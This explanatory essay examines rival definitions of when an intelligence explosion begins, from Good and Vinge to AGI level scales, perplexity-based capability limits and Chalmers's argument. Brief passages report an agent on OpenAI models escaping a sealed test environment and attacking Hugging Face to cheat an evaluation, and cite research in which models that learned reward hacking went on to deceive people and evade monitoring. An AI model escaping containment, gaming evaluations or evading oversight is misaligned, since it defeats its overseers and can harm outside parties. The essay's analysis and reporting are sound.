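# Defining when an intelligence explosion begins: thresholds of capability, self-design and investment

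## What an intelligence explosion is, and the claim that it has begun

An intelligence explosion is rapidly accelerating growth in the ability of artificial intelligence (AI), driven by AI systems that build better AI systems. The idea dates from the 1960s and is often called "the singularity", a term from futurism for the turning point in history that such an explosion would bring. For decades, the people who discussed it were mostly mathematicians, futurists and science-fiction writers. In 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies began to say in public that the turning point had come or was close. Anyone who has to settle a forecast or write a rule based on these statements needs to know what would count as reaching that point, but the company heads do not agree on this.

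### The claims of 2026

In May 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, closed Google's developer conference by saying "We're at the foothills of the singularity", Semafor reported. Two months later Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, went further, saying on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and now runs a competitor, posted much the same on X. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes the incident behind Musk's post. An agent running on two OpenAI models had broken out of a sealed test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an internal evaluation.

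Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had been more cautious in June. *When AI builds itself* says that AI that can design and develop its own successor without human help may come sooner than most institutions expect, but it also says "We are not there yet".

Read as headlines, these statements contradict one another. The contradiction mostly goes away once each speaker's yardstick is on the table.

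Hassabis explained the "foothills" a few days later at Stanford University, in a conversation that McDowell (2026) published. He described the singularity as the era around the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the general mental abilities of a person, which he put a few years away, around 2030. His usage has varied slightly, since he had told Semafor that the word meant "the era that we're in". Altman had set a lower bar in June 2025. His essay *The Gentle Singularity* describes a gradual change in which "wonders become routine, and then table stakes", the least that anyone expects. Quiroz-Gutierrez observes that, on a gradual reading, each new ability can pass for another sign of arrival, which makes the claim easy to support and hard to refute.

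Musk has applied the word to several different things. Ma (2026) reported in *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk* that in February he applied it to a social network for AI agents. By August, the justification quoted in Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* was that "AI is already superhuman at many things", which is a much easier standard to meet than being superhuman at everything.

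The speakers describe the current state of the technology in surprisingly similar ways. Altman conceded in 2025 that AI-aided research is not the same as a system rewriting its own code autonomously, and called it "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". Recursive self-improvement is the loop in which AI contributes to making better AI; in the larval version, humans still take part at every step. Hassabis, in an interview for Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), spoke of "soft self-improvement", with coding agents making human engineers much more productive. Anthropic reported that Claude matches or beats skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but lags well behind them in choosing goals. All three descriptions could be true at once. The speakers' forecasts differ, but they could agree on every fact about 2026 and still disagree about whether the singularity has begun.

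Anthropic and its co-founder Jack Clark have described different thresholds. In October Clark told an audience at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok that "The singularity is here", in a speech reprinted in *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (Clark, 2026). His criterion was AI drastically speeding up science and technology as a whole. Anthropic's June statement was about AI building its successor on its own. AI could drastically speed up science and technology for years without being able to build its successor alone.

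Critics of Altman and Musk apply their own standards. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a singularity would require AI to set its own goals and sustain itself, neither of which happened in the Hugging Face attack. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, doubts that there will be a single magic moment and considers "foothills" a safer word. Who is right depends on the threshold used as well as the evidence.

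### Where the thresholds come from

The word "singularity" entered the discussion through the mathematician John von Neumann. In a 1958 tribute, his colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with him about accelerating technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. Von Neumann did not specify a machine or a level of intelligence.

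In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good inferred that such a machine could design even better ones, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion".

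Good's standard is very high. The machine must be far better at every intellectual activity than the cleverest person at that activity. A system that outclassed every living mathematician and programmer would still fall short if some people were better at, say, negotiation.

For the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, the defining event was the arrival of superhuman intelligence. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993), he expected it between 2005 and 2030 and thought it could come from AI, computer networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, or biological improvement of the brain. He expected progress to speed up afterwards because something more intelligent than people would be driving it.

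Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, use Vinge to reject Altman's claim. On their reading, "singularity" has a precise meaning that requires machines to exceed human intelligence and to improve themselves repeatedly. They argue that current systems do neither. Vinge's own usage is looser. He writes in one passage that "superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity" and in another that the essence is the "intellectual runaway". The two would coincide only if superhuman intelligence reliably led to runaway progress, which is still in question.

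Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, found this kind of slippage throughout the literature. Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, lists nine meanings:

- accelerating change
- technology that helps to improve technology
- an intelligence explosion
- the emergence of superintelligence
- a horizon beyond which prediction fails
- a shift to a new form of organisation
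- a crisis brought on by growing complexity
- the inflexion point at which growth starts to slow down
- infinite progress in finite time

The inflexion point is nearly the opposite of what most people have in mind. Infinite progress is a mathematical singularity, where a modelled quantity becomes infinite. Sandberg notes that few if any writers think such a singularity plausible. Some critics have nonetheless dismissed the whole subject as unphysical because they assume that every version involves one.

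Sandberg finds three main groupings in the list, and they match the three "schools" that the forum LessWrong credits to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. The first is accelerating change, the school of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who extrapolates computing trends to predict human-level AI around 2029 and a merging of humans and computers around 2045. The second is unpredictability, Vinge's theme that people cannot foresee what minds greater than theirs will do. The third is the intelligence explosion, which is Good's feedback loop.

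Only the feedback loop lends itself to a threshold. In an intelligence explosion, AI does work that produces better AI, and an observer can check each causal step. Steady exponential growth has no natural starting point because its curve has the same shape everywhere, and it can continue with people doing all the research. Unpredictability depends on the forecaster, and a better one would see further ahead without any change in the machines.

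### How an AI system is made

The large language models behind today's chatbots and agents improve from one model to the next, much as cars do from one year to the next. They do not rewrite themselves as they run, though talk of AI improving itself suggests that. Each is built around a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which the developer fixes before release. Riemer and Peter point out that the attack on Hugging Face did not change the model behind it, which learned nothing from the experience.

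The work starts when someone suspects that a different mix of training text, or a new way of rewarding correct answers, would produce a more capable model. Engineers turn the idea into code. Experiments follow, usually on small models, because trying every idea at full size would cost too much. Promising changes go into a full training run, in which tens of thousands of specialist chips process vast amounts of data and gradually adjust the model's weights. Staff then test the new model, decide which results to trust, and choose what to try next.

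All of this requires compute, the computing power used to train AI systems, run them and carry out experiments. Developers pay for compute with money from customers and investors. Any of these inputs can become a bottleneck, meaning that a shortage of it limits progress however abundant the others are. Anthropic mentions chip fabrication and the expansion of electricity grids as possible bottlenecks. If they do limit progress, smarter models alone would not speed it up much.

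Three criteria for the start of an intelligence explosion pick out different parts of this process:

- Under the **capability threshold**, the explosion begins when machines surpass a stated human level across a stated range of tasks.
- Under the **self-design threshold**, it begins when machines do a stated share of the work of designing and building their successors.
- Under the **investment threshold**, it begins when investors commit money to building designs that machines have produced.

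The capability threshold depends on what the finished model can do, regardless of who made it. Good, Vinge and Musk all argue from capability, but they set the threshold at very different levels. The self-design threshold depends on how much of the development work AI does, including the ideas, code, experiments and training decisions. Anthropic's "not there yet" refers to this threshold, which it sets at AI doing all of the work. Axios reported that, as of August, humans still selected research goals, validated results and oversaw the computing infrastructure.

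The investment threshold requires someone to pay to build a design that a machine has produced. Axios reports that investors have already put hundreds of millions of dollars into Recursive Superintelligence, a company pursuing self-improving AI. However, funding a company that hopes to automate research does not meet that requirement.

### Two meanings of "self-sustaining"

People who say that an intelligence explosion would sustain itself may mean that AI progress would continue without human work, or that it would keep accelerating without growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs. The term *self-sustaining acceleration* refers to the second meaning.

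A simple equation from Sandberg's review shows how far apart these are:

X′(t) = g · X(t)^φ

Suppose the level of AI ability, X, rises at a speed X′ = gX^φ, where the constant g is a fixed supply of outside inputs and the exponent φ (phi) measures how strongly existing ability helps to produce more. The time X takes to double is then proportional to X^(1−φ), so each doubling is faster than the last if φ is above 1 and slower if φ is below 1.

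Suppose the first doubling takes a year. If φ is 1, every later doubling also takes a year, which is ordinary exponential growth. If φ is 2, the next doubling takes six months and the one after that takes three months, so the model reaches a mathematical singularity at the end of the second year. If φ is one half, each doubling takes about 41 per cent longer than the one before.

Removing humans from the loop is neither necessary nor sufficient for self-sustaining acceleration. If machines do all the research in a laboratory but φ is one half, progress continues without human work but slows down, because the difficulty of finding improvements grows faster than the machines' ability to find them. If φ is 2, progress accelerates even in a laboratory where a fixed group of people still chooses every research goal and their work is indispensable.

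No real quantity becomes infinite, but Sandberg thinks a model in which one does can describe growth well for a time, until other factors take over and the model no longer applies. A usable definition of self-sustaining acceleration therefore has to state how long the acceleration must last, or over how many doublings.

The definition also has to settle what counts as "outside". In 2025 Altman described "a flywheel of compounding infrastructure buildout" (quoted by thezvi in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*), in which AI creates economic value that pays for more computing infrastructure. Sandberg describes a growth model with a similar loop, in which part of economic output becomes new capital and some of that capital goes into research. Growth in that model can become explosive with a fixed population, even where neither past innovation nor capital would be enough alone. If AI's earnings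 buy the chips, the extra compute comes from inside the wider economic loop but from outside the research process. The definition above counts all growth in compute as an outside input, whoever pays for it, so an expansion that depends on ever more chips does not qualify as self-sustaining acceleration.

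## Choosing the human level that machines must surpass

Checking whether machines have passed a capability threshold requires knowing which humans they must surpass, on which tasks, at what cost and how reliably. The comparison could be with a typical adult or the best living mathematician, and the tasks could be answering exam questions or running a business. Machines might qualify at any price or only if they are cheaper than humans, and they might need to succeed once in fifty attempts or nearly every time. The published definitions of AGI specify some of these details and leave others open.

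### Which human

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind who helped coin the term AGI, uses one of the lowest standards. His scale, as described in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, starts at **minimal AGI**, an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. **Full AGI** covers the entire range of human cognition, including exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories and symphonies. Artificial superintelligence goes beyond that.

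Legg had earlier used "AGI" without a qualifier to mean something close to the minimal version, "better than typical human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks". Marcus, in *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, objected that this shifted the standard from the definition the two had discussed in public a year before. Splitting the term answers part of his objection, as long as people specify "minimal" when they mean that version.

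Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a finer scale in 2023. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel set out its upper levels in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025):

- **Level 1, Emerging:** about as good as an unskilled person, or somewhat better
- **Level 2, Competent:** at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks
- **Level 3, Expert:** at the 90th percentile
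- **Level 4, Virtuoso:** at the 99th percentile
- **Level 5, Superhuman:** better than all humans

Measuring machines against "skilled adults" sets a much higher bar than measuring them against all adults. To meet it in Turkish translation, a machine would have to match the median professional translator rather than the median adult, who cannot translate Turkish at all. A Competent AGI would therefore match ordinary professionals across most fields, which is far more than the average person can do.

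Dan Hendrycks and colleagues chose an intermediate level in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), where a system qualifies if it is at least as versatile and proficient in mental tasks as a well-educated adult. OpenAI's charter speaks of "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and doesn't specify which humans. The comparison is naturally with people paid to do that work, so the standard is closer to a professional's than to an average person's. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists the most demanding definition, under which AI must perform every human cognitive skill "better than the smartest humans", roughly the level Good chose in 1965.

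A system could outdo every individual and still fall short of people working together, who can do things no one person can, such as turn quartz into a working computer chip. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI-testing organisation METR, proposed a milestone based on this collective ability in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, which she called a **completely self-sufficient AI population**. This is a set of AI systems, with the chips, factories, power supply and robots they depend on, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

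Cotra prefers this milestone to "AGI" because people interpret phrases such as "virtually all" and "cognitive tasks" in very different ways. It is harder to water down, because the AI systems would have to repair their own power grid, mine their own materials and find substitutes when those ran out. The milestone also depends on which work people have handed over to AI. If humans still built the power stations, it might go unmet even though AI could have learned to do the work. Cotra regards that as an advantage, and expects companies to automate their own supply chains quickly once they can. Cotra concedes that there would still be an ambiguous period when a few people remained at work and nobody knew how replaceable they were.

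However, this milestone probably comes too late to mark the start of an intelligence explosion, because AI systems could be designing better AI systems for years while people still mined the quartz.

### Which tasks

Older definitions often included physical work. *What is AGI?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes an "employment test" by the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson, in which machines must be able to do the jobs that people are paid to do. The researcher Ben Goertzel suggested a test in which a robot enrols at a university, attends classes as people do and earns a degree. A chatbot that could answer every exam question would still fail Goertzel's test because it has no body.

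Legg and Hendrycks restrict their definitions to cognitive tasks. OpenAI's definition does not, so it depends on how "most" work is measured. Measuring by hours includes a great deal of cooking, caring, cleaning and building, while measuring by wages gives more weight to law, finance and software. A system without a body might meet the definition by wages years before it did by hours.

Hendrycks and colleagues avoid the problem by testing abilities instead of jobs. They adapt tests from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from a century of testing. The tests cover ten abilities, including general knowledge, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory and visual processing. This makes the definition unusually easy to check. But as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out, Hendrycks and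 colleagues do not state whether it is enough for a system to perform well when someone prompts it. OpenAI's definition requires a system to be "highly autonomous", so performing well when prompted is not enough to meet it.

The DeepMind levels class each system as either "narrow" or "general". *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticise this binary and propose five grades of generality, based on how many tasks an agent masters and how varied they are. The criticism seems right, because later writers disagree about where the original scheme puts the same generation of systems. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel place the systems of about 2024 at "Emerging AGI", while *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) lists them as "Competent" narrow AI, short of any level of AGI. Both descriptions fit a chatbot that matches professionals at some tasks and beginners at the rest.

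Google DeepMind has since published a successor framework based on cognitive abilities, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, in which Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) criticize existing tests for lacking robust comparisons with people. A threshold such as "the 50th percentile of skilled adults" cannot be applied until skilled adults have taken the same test as the machine under the same conditions.

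### Cost, speed and reliability

None of these definitions limits what the machine may cost to run. If a machine outperformed a professional chemist but cost ten times the chemist's salary, it would surpass the human level, yet no laboratory would replace the chemist with it. OpenAI's phrase "economically valuable" suggests that cost should count, but a machine can outperform a person without being cheaper. A threshold meant to capture large effects on the pace of research needs a cost limit, such as "at no more than the cost of the human labour it replaces".

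The Hendrycks definition includes speed as one of its ten abilities. For most purposes, a time limit per task would be simpler. The limit should apply to the human as well, because a person can do more with a week and a library than with an hour and a pencil.

A human level of reliability is harder to choose, because the success rate that matters depends on the task. If one uncorrected mistake ruins a 100-step job, a system that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will succeed only about 37 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). A human employee who makes more mistakes but notices and fixes them will do better.

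A low success rate matters much less where attempts are cheap and a correct answer is easy to recognise. If a system proves one conjecture in fifty at $5 an attempt, each proof costs $250 on average, plus the cost of checking. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that any success rate above zero on scientific breakthroughs would be transformative, and that improving on it is a bonus. A single pass mark for all tasks would therefore be too lenient for the long jobs and too strict for the proofs.

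### Uneven ability, and what an average hides

A person who does well on one kind of mental test tends to do well on others. Psychologists call the common factor *g*, for general intelligence, and it is why a short test can give some indication of a person's overall abilities. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* observes that AI researchers have argued about "general intelligence" largely without reference to this work. The omission matters because the human pattern may not hold for machines. A person who can solve postgraduate physics problems can almost certainly remember what happened at work yesterday, but a language model that can solve the same problems may be unable to remember earlier events.

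Cotra describes this unevenness in the AI agents of January 2026. They surpassed human experts on one-shot tasks, where the whole problem fits into a single request, but they were worse than people at learning on the job and at flexible long-term memory, so they succeeded less often at long, open-ended projects.

A single score can conceal all of this. Hendrycks and colleagues give each of the ten abilities equal weight and take the ordinary average, so that 100 per cent stands for the well-educated adult. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 per cent. GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57 per cent, or 58 in the version that *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) reproduces. Four of the ten abilities show what lay underneath:

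| Ability | GPT-4 (%) | GPT-5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval from long-term memory | 40 | 40 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 40 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 60 |
| Speed | 30 | 30 |
| Average of all ten | 27 | 58 |

The overall score more than doubled, but the scores for retrieval and speed did not change. Someone extrapolating from the overall score alone might expect parity within a couple of years without asking what would improve retrieval and speed.

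*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* objects to the ordinary average because it lets strength in one ability make up for the absence of another. The geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and takes a root, penalizes low scores more heavily. For GPT-4, the ordinary average of the four abilities in the table is 17.5, but the geometric mean is zero because a single zero makes the whole product zero. For GPT-5, whose four scores are closer together, the two figures are 42.5 and about 41. The geometric mean is the better guide when a job needs both sight and memory, while the ordinary average is better when a worker can use one ability to get around the lack of another.

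GPT-5's score of 57 per cent also does not mean that it had covered 57 per cent of the distance. As the forum post on benchmark scores argues, a higher score is good evidence that one model is better than another, but not of how much better. The last few points may be the easiest to gain, or they may take a decade.

### Whether machines already match the average person

According to Cotra, the AI policy writer Dean Ball argued around the start of 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition of it. Cotra disagreed, arguing that the model could not do some useful cognitive tasks that people do, such as managing a profitable vending machine.

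The vending machine example is not a very strong reply to the claim about OpenAI's definition, which requires only "most economically valuable work", so a system could be very bad at retail and still qualify. The example is a stronger objection under the definition that Cotra quotes from Wikipedia, which requires a system to match humans across "virtually all cognitive tasks", because many ordinary adults could keep a small machine stocked and priced.

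Cotra's point about learning on the job is more fundamental. In nearly every occupation, new employees are not much use for the first month, and they improve by remembering what went wrong. A system that cannot do this is at a disadvantage in a large share of all jobs, which matters even under a definition that requires only "most". Cotra also doubts that better prompts or software around the model would be enough to fix this. A defender of Ball could answer that only the results matter, which is also the principle behind the DeepMind levels. A model's poor memory would then be irrelevant if good written notes let it do the work as well as an experienced employee. That reply is fair, but it needs evidence from long jobs, where Cotra reports that agents did worse.

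*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* also argues against the claim. It considers a strong version, that current systems have reached the level of a well-educated adult, and applies the psychologists' test for that level. The systems fail because the test requires parity across the full range of abilities, and theirs are uneven.

These arguments are based on models from 2024 and 2025, and the models of late 2026 are considerably stronger. OpenAI reports that one of its recent models has started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. This greatly strengthens the case that AI surpasses people at self-contained intellectual problems. But it provides little evidence about whether a system can learn a job by doing it, which is the point now in dispute when people ask whether AI has surpassed the average human.

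### One model against three people

GPT-5 is a useful test case because it has separate scores for different abilities, measured against people. OpenAI has since released several stronger models, so the verdicts below apply only to GPT-5. They depend on the assumption that the professional and the expert have at least the general abilities of a well-educated adult.

| Rival | GPT-5 on knowledge-heavy abilities | GPT-5 on all ten abilities |
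|---|---|---|
| Average adult | Probably passes | Fails |
| Professional | Undecided | Fails |
| Best expert | Undecided | Fails |

GPT-5 did well in the areas that depend on knowledge, and it probably surpasses the average adult in them, because the average adult knows less than the well-educated adult who defines the top of the scale. But the average adult can see, hear and form lasting memories about as well as a graduate can. GPT-5 scored 40 per cent for visual processing and had a severe deficit in storing long-term memories, so it falls short of the average adult when every area is compared.

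Full marks on the knowledge-heavy abilities show that a system has reached the level of a well-educated adult, but not whether it matches a professional or the best expert, because the scale stops there. An accountant and a Fields medallist could both get full marks in mathematics. To tell them apart, a tester would need problems from each one's work, with human results for comparison. On tests of this kind, a system that fails a lower standard also falls short of the higher ones, but passing doesn't show that it meets them.

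The right-hand column is also stricter than it looks. Requiring parity on all ten abilities would exclude many people. A blind mathematician, for example, would score nothing for visual processing, yet nobody would conclude that this person lacked general intelligence. Averaging the scores instead would admit a system with no memory. A workable threshold probably has to name the essential abilities and set a minimum for each.

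### Perplexity as a limit

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a different way to mark progress beyond human ability. *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, calls for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Constantin (2026) summarises its two principles in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*: limits can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a developer should have to show that it has enough safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI backs *perplexity* as the measure, calling it its "closest approximation of model IQ".

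Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The model reads a passage one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The tester records the probability p that it gave to the token that actually came next. Over N tokens,

log-perplexity = −(1/N) · (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N)

and perplexity is the exponential of this figure. A model that always gave the right token one chance in four would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. Lower is better. Researchers also call log-perplexity the *loss*, and they measure it after *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

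In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, regards modern AI as mostly a matter of harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a good predictor on a very large body of data. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics about 0.76, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). If these are natural logarithms, as is usual for training loss, the typical probability of the right token rose from 37 per cent for GPT-3.5 to 47 per cent for the latest of these models. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, and proposes that developers commit to stopping at an agreed level until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour better.

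The measure works, in Pachocki's words, "regardless of the degree of automation of the development process", so it measures only capability. But a log-perplexity of 0.7 does not correspond to the level of an average adult, a professional or any other person. The only reference to humans is in the condition attached to the limit. Altman and Brockman want the first threshold to depend on whether humans can still monitor what the models do. As Constantin notes, they do not specify where that threshold should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

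Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomes the data and shares the aim of avoiding recursive self-improvement without human oversight. He calls loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit because it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Anthropic also objects that a cap would give developers an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, and that they could use the waiting time to find better ways to train models.

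There is striking evidence that loss misses much of what makes a model capable. Lorica compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. The Chinese column 极客慢生活 (2026) gives more of Kaplan's figures in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*. Both models had a loss of about 0.90. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, which should have made it the strongest of the three, but it scored 137, well below o3. A limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3.

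Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated this gap for models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, overall benchmark scores still rose about half as fast as they did at the frontier of these open models (52 per cent, with a range of 35 to 75). If the same held for the leading companies, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. The true effect might well be smaller, because a cap would also give companies more reason to look for gains elsewhere.

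Log-perplexity is also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models each have a total loss of 130 units on the same passage. If one splits the passage into 130 tokens, its log-perplexity is 1.0. If the other splits it into 200, its log-perplexity is 0.65, and it appears to have passed Pachocki's window even though it is no better at prediction. Dividing the loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this distortion. The companies would still have to agree on a common test text, because each now uses its own data and units, according to Faisal (2026) in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*.

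Kaplan worries about reinforcement learning for reasons of safety as well as measurement. A model that learns from rewards may find ways to collect them without doing what its developers wanted. 极客慢生活 cites Anthropic research from 2025 in which models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks later deceived people and evaded monitoring. A cap that shifted effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning could make models harder to trust at the same measured level.

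Some people who see perplexity's faults still defend it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that it misses "at least half the picture", but he wants every leading developer to publish it. He also quotes Cotra, who calls it a natural metric to track and to build limits around. Its record as an early warning is mixed. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's figure hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although later stages of training improved the models enormously in those nearly three years. The figure then began to fall quickly in 2026. In the same discussion, Eliezer Yudkowsky remarks that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale. Developers know in hindsight that groundbreaking mathematics arrived at about 0.76, but they cannot yet predict which human a model at 0.70 will surpass, or at what.

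## Testing the step from surpassing humans to runaway progress

Even a precise definition of human-level capability does not settle what happens after machines pass that level. A system could outperform every living person and then improve slowly for decades. People who expect faster progress usually rely on Good's 1965 argument that a machine cleverer than its designers could build a better machine than they did.

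### Good's argument in steps

Good put the whole argument into one sentence. Written out, it runs as follows:

1. A machine far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So the machine can design better machines than any human can.
4. Humans designed this machine, so anything better than humans can design is also better than the machine itself.
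5. Each new machine is a better designer than the last, so the same reasoning applies to it.
6. So machine intelligence keeps rising and leaves human intelligence far behind.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, supplies step 4, which Good skipped. Without this step, the argument would show that the machine designs better than humans do, but not that it can improve on itself.

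Step 3 compares the machine with individuals, but large teams design frontier AI systems, and a machine could be better than each member of a team without being better than the team. Good's phrase "far surpass" allows some margin for this, though he doesn't say how much.

There is a bigger gap before step 6, because the first five steps don't establish how large each improvement is. A quantity can rise at every step and still stay below a fixed limit. For example, the sequence 1, 1½, 1¾ and so on never reaches 2. Good was therefore too confident in writing that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

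Chalmers parodies Good's argument to show the gap between surpassing humans and runaway progress. The parody, prompted by a teacher's remark at a discussion in Berkeley, appears in his reply to 26 commentaries, a second paper also called *The Singularity*. If we taught someone to surpass every existing teacher, this "superteacher" could train even better teachers, since training teachers is part of teaching, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Hardly anyone would expect that to happen. Chalmers suggests two reasons: we may not know how to train a superteacher, and a teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better, because the brain's capacity is limited. Anyone who accepts Good's argument has to explain why designing AI is different.

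### Why the average adult is the wrong rival

Good's argument depends on the machine surpassing "any man however clever". If it surpassed only the average adult, step 3 would be the claim that it can design better AI systems than the average adult, who cannot design a frontier AI system at all. A program that could build a simple classifier for handwritten digits would beat most adults at designing AI, but it would be no use to a leading laboratory.

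Good knew of a related objection, which B. V. Bowden had raised on British television in 1962. Bowden argued that a machine only as intelligent as a person would be pointless, because people can produce human brains more easily by having children. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that the machine could reach ultraintelligence at double the cost. If he was right, a machine of average ability would matter because a much better one would be easy to reach. However, he gave no evidence for the figure, and an argument that relies on it is about the ultraintelligent machine rather than the average one.

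### Copies, speed and training

A better defense of the average-adult version is that a developer with one such machine can run as many copies as its chips allow, run them at faster than human speed, and train them all to do research. If 100,000 copies each worked at ten times human speed, they would do a million person-years of work every year.

Chalmers argues that speed and numbers could produce something close to an explosion even if machines hit a ceiling not far above human intelligence. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years, and thinks it would be at least as far beyond people as people are beyond dogs. But this example starts with geniuses, and an argument that starts with average adults needs several further assumptions.

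The most important assumption is that training can turn an average mind into a capable researcher. A million people who cannot understand how a training run works will not design a better one by working longer. If a machine learns only as well as an average adult, years of instruction may not make it a capable researcher, just as they don't for most people. If it learns much better, it soon has an expert's ability in AI research, and the comparison with the average adult no longer matters.

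More copies also have to produce more progress. Identical copies share blind spots and will often try the same ideas. If a laboratory could duplicate its best researcher, two of her might do nearly twice as much, but a laboratory staffed entirely by her would have nobody to notice the mistakes she always makes. But a laboratory that hires a thousand more people has to accept weaker candidates as it grows, while the thousandth copy is as good as the first and can retrain in a different speciality. Copying probably works very well at first and less well as the number of copies grows.

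Finally, the research must not be held up by anything the copies cannot supply. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, David Thorstad (2024) borrows an example from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. If one-tenth of a process cannot be sped up, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. In a laboratory, that tenth might be the time spent waiting for experiments to finish, which a million extra researchers would not shorten. The copies would also need chips to run on, and the experiments need chips too.

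The tenth might instead be work that only people can do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this case with two kinds of progress. Gains in efficiency let the same chips run more AI workers, while gains in capability reduce the share of tasks that only humans can do. In its model, the weaker of the two effects eventually determines how much research capacity grows as the technology improves. Running ever more AI workers therefore helps very little if people still have to do an essential part of the work.

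### Chalmers's version

Chalmers replaced Good's single threshold with three. **AI** is at least as intelligent as an average human, **AI+** is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and **AI++** is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. He then argued:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
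4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Each premise also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems, such as a war, a shortage of resources or a decision not to use it.

In Chalmers's argument, the average-level machine does not have to design anything. He expects people to get from AI to AI+ by ordinary engineering, because they can improve almost any program they write, so whoever reaches AI through machine learning will soon find a better learning method. He makes an exception for simulating a human brain, since a more accurate simulation would not be any cleverer. Good's feedback loop starts only after AI+, so machines pass the average adult before the explosion begins, and people may do all the work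 in between.

The step from AI+ to AI++ rests on what Chalmers calls the **proportionality thesis**: a gain in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose people build a first AI+ that is δ times as intelligent as they are, where δ (delta) is greater than 1. By the thesis, it can design a system at least δ times as intelligent as the best that people can design. It is itself something that people designed, so its successor is at least δ times as intelligent as it is. The same holds for the next machine, which gives

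G(n) ≥ δⁿ · G(0)

where G(0) is the human level and G(n) is the level of the nth generation of machines. If AI++ means a hundred times the human level, a δ of 1.1 gets there in 49 generations.

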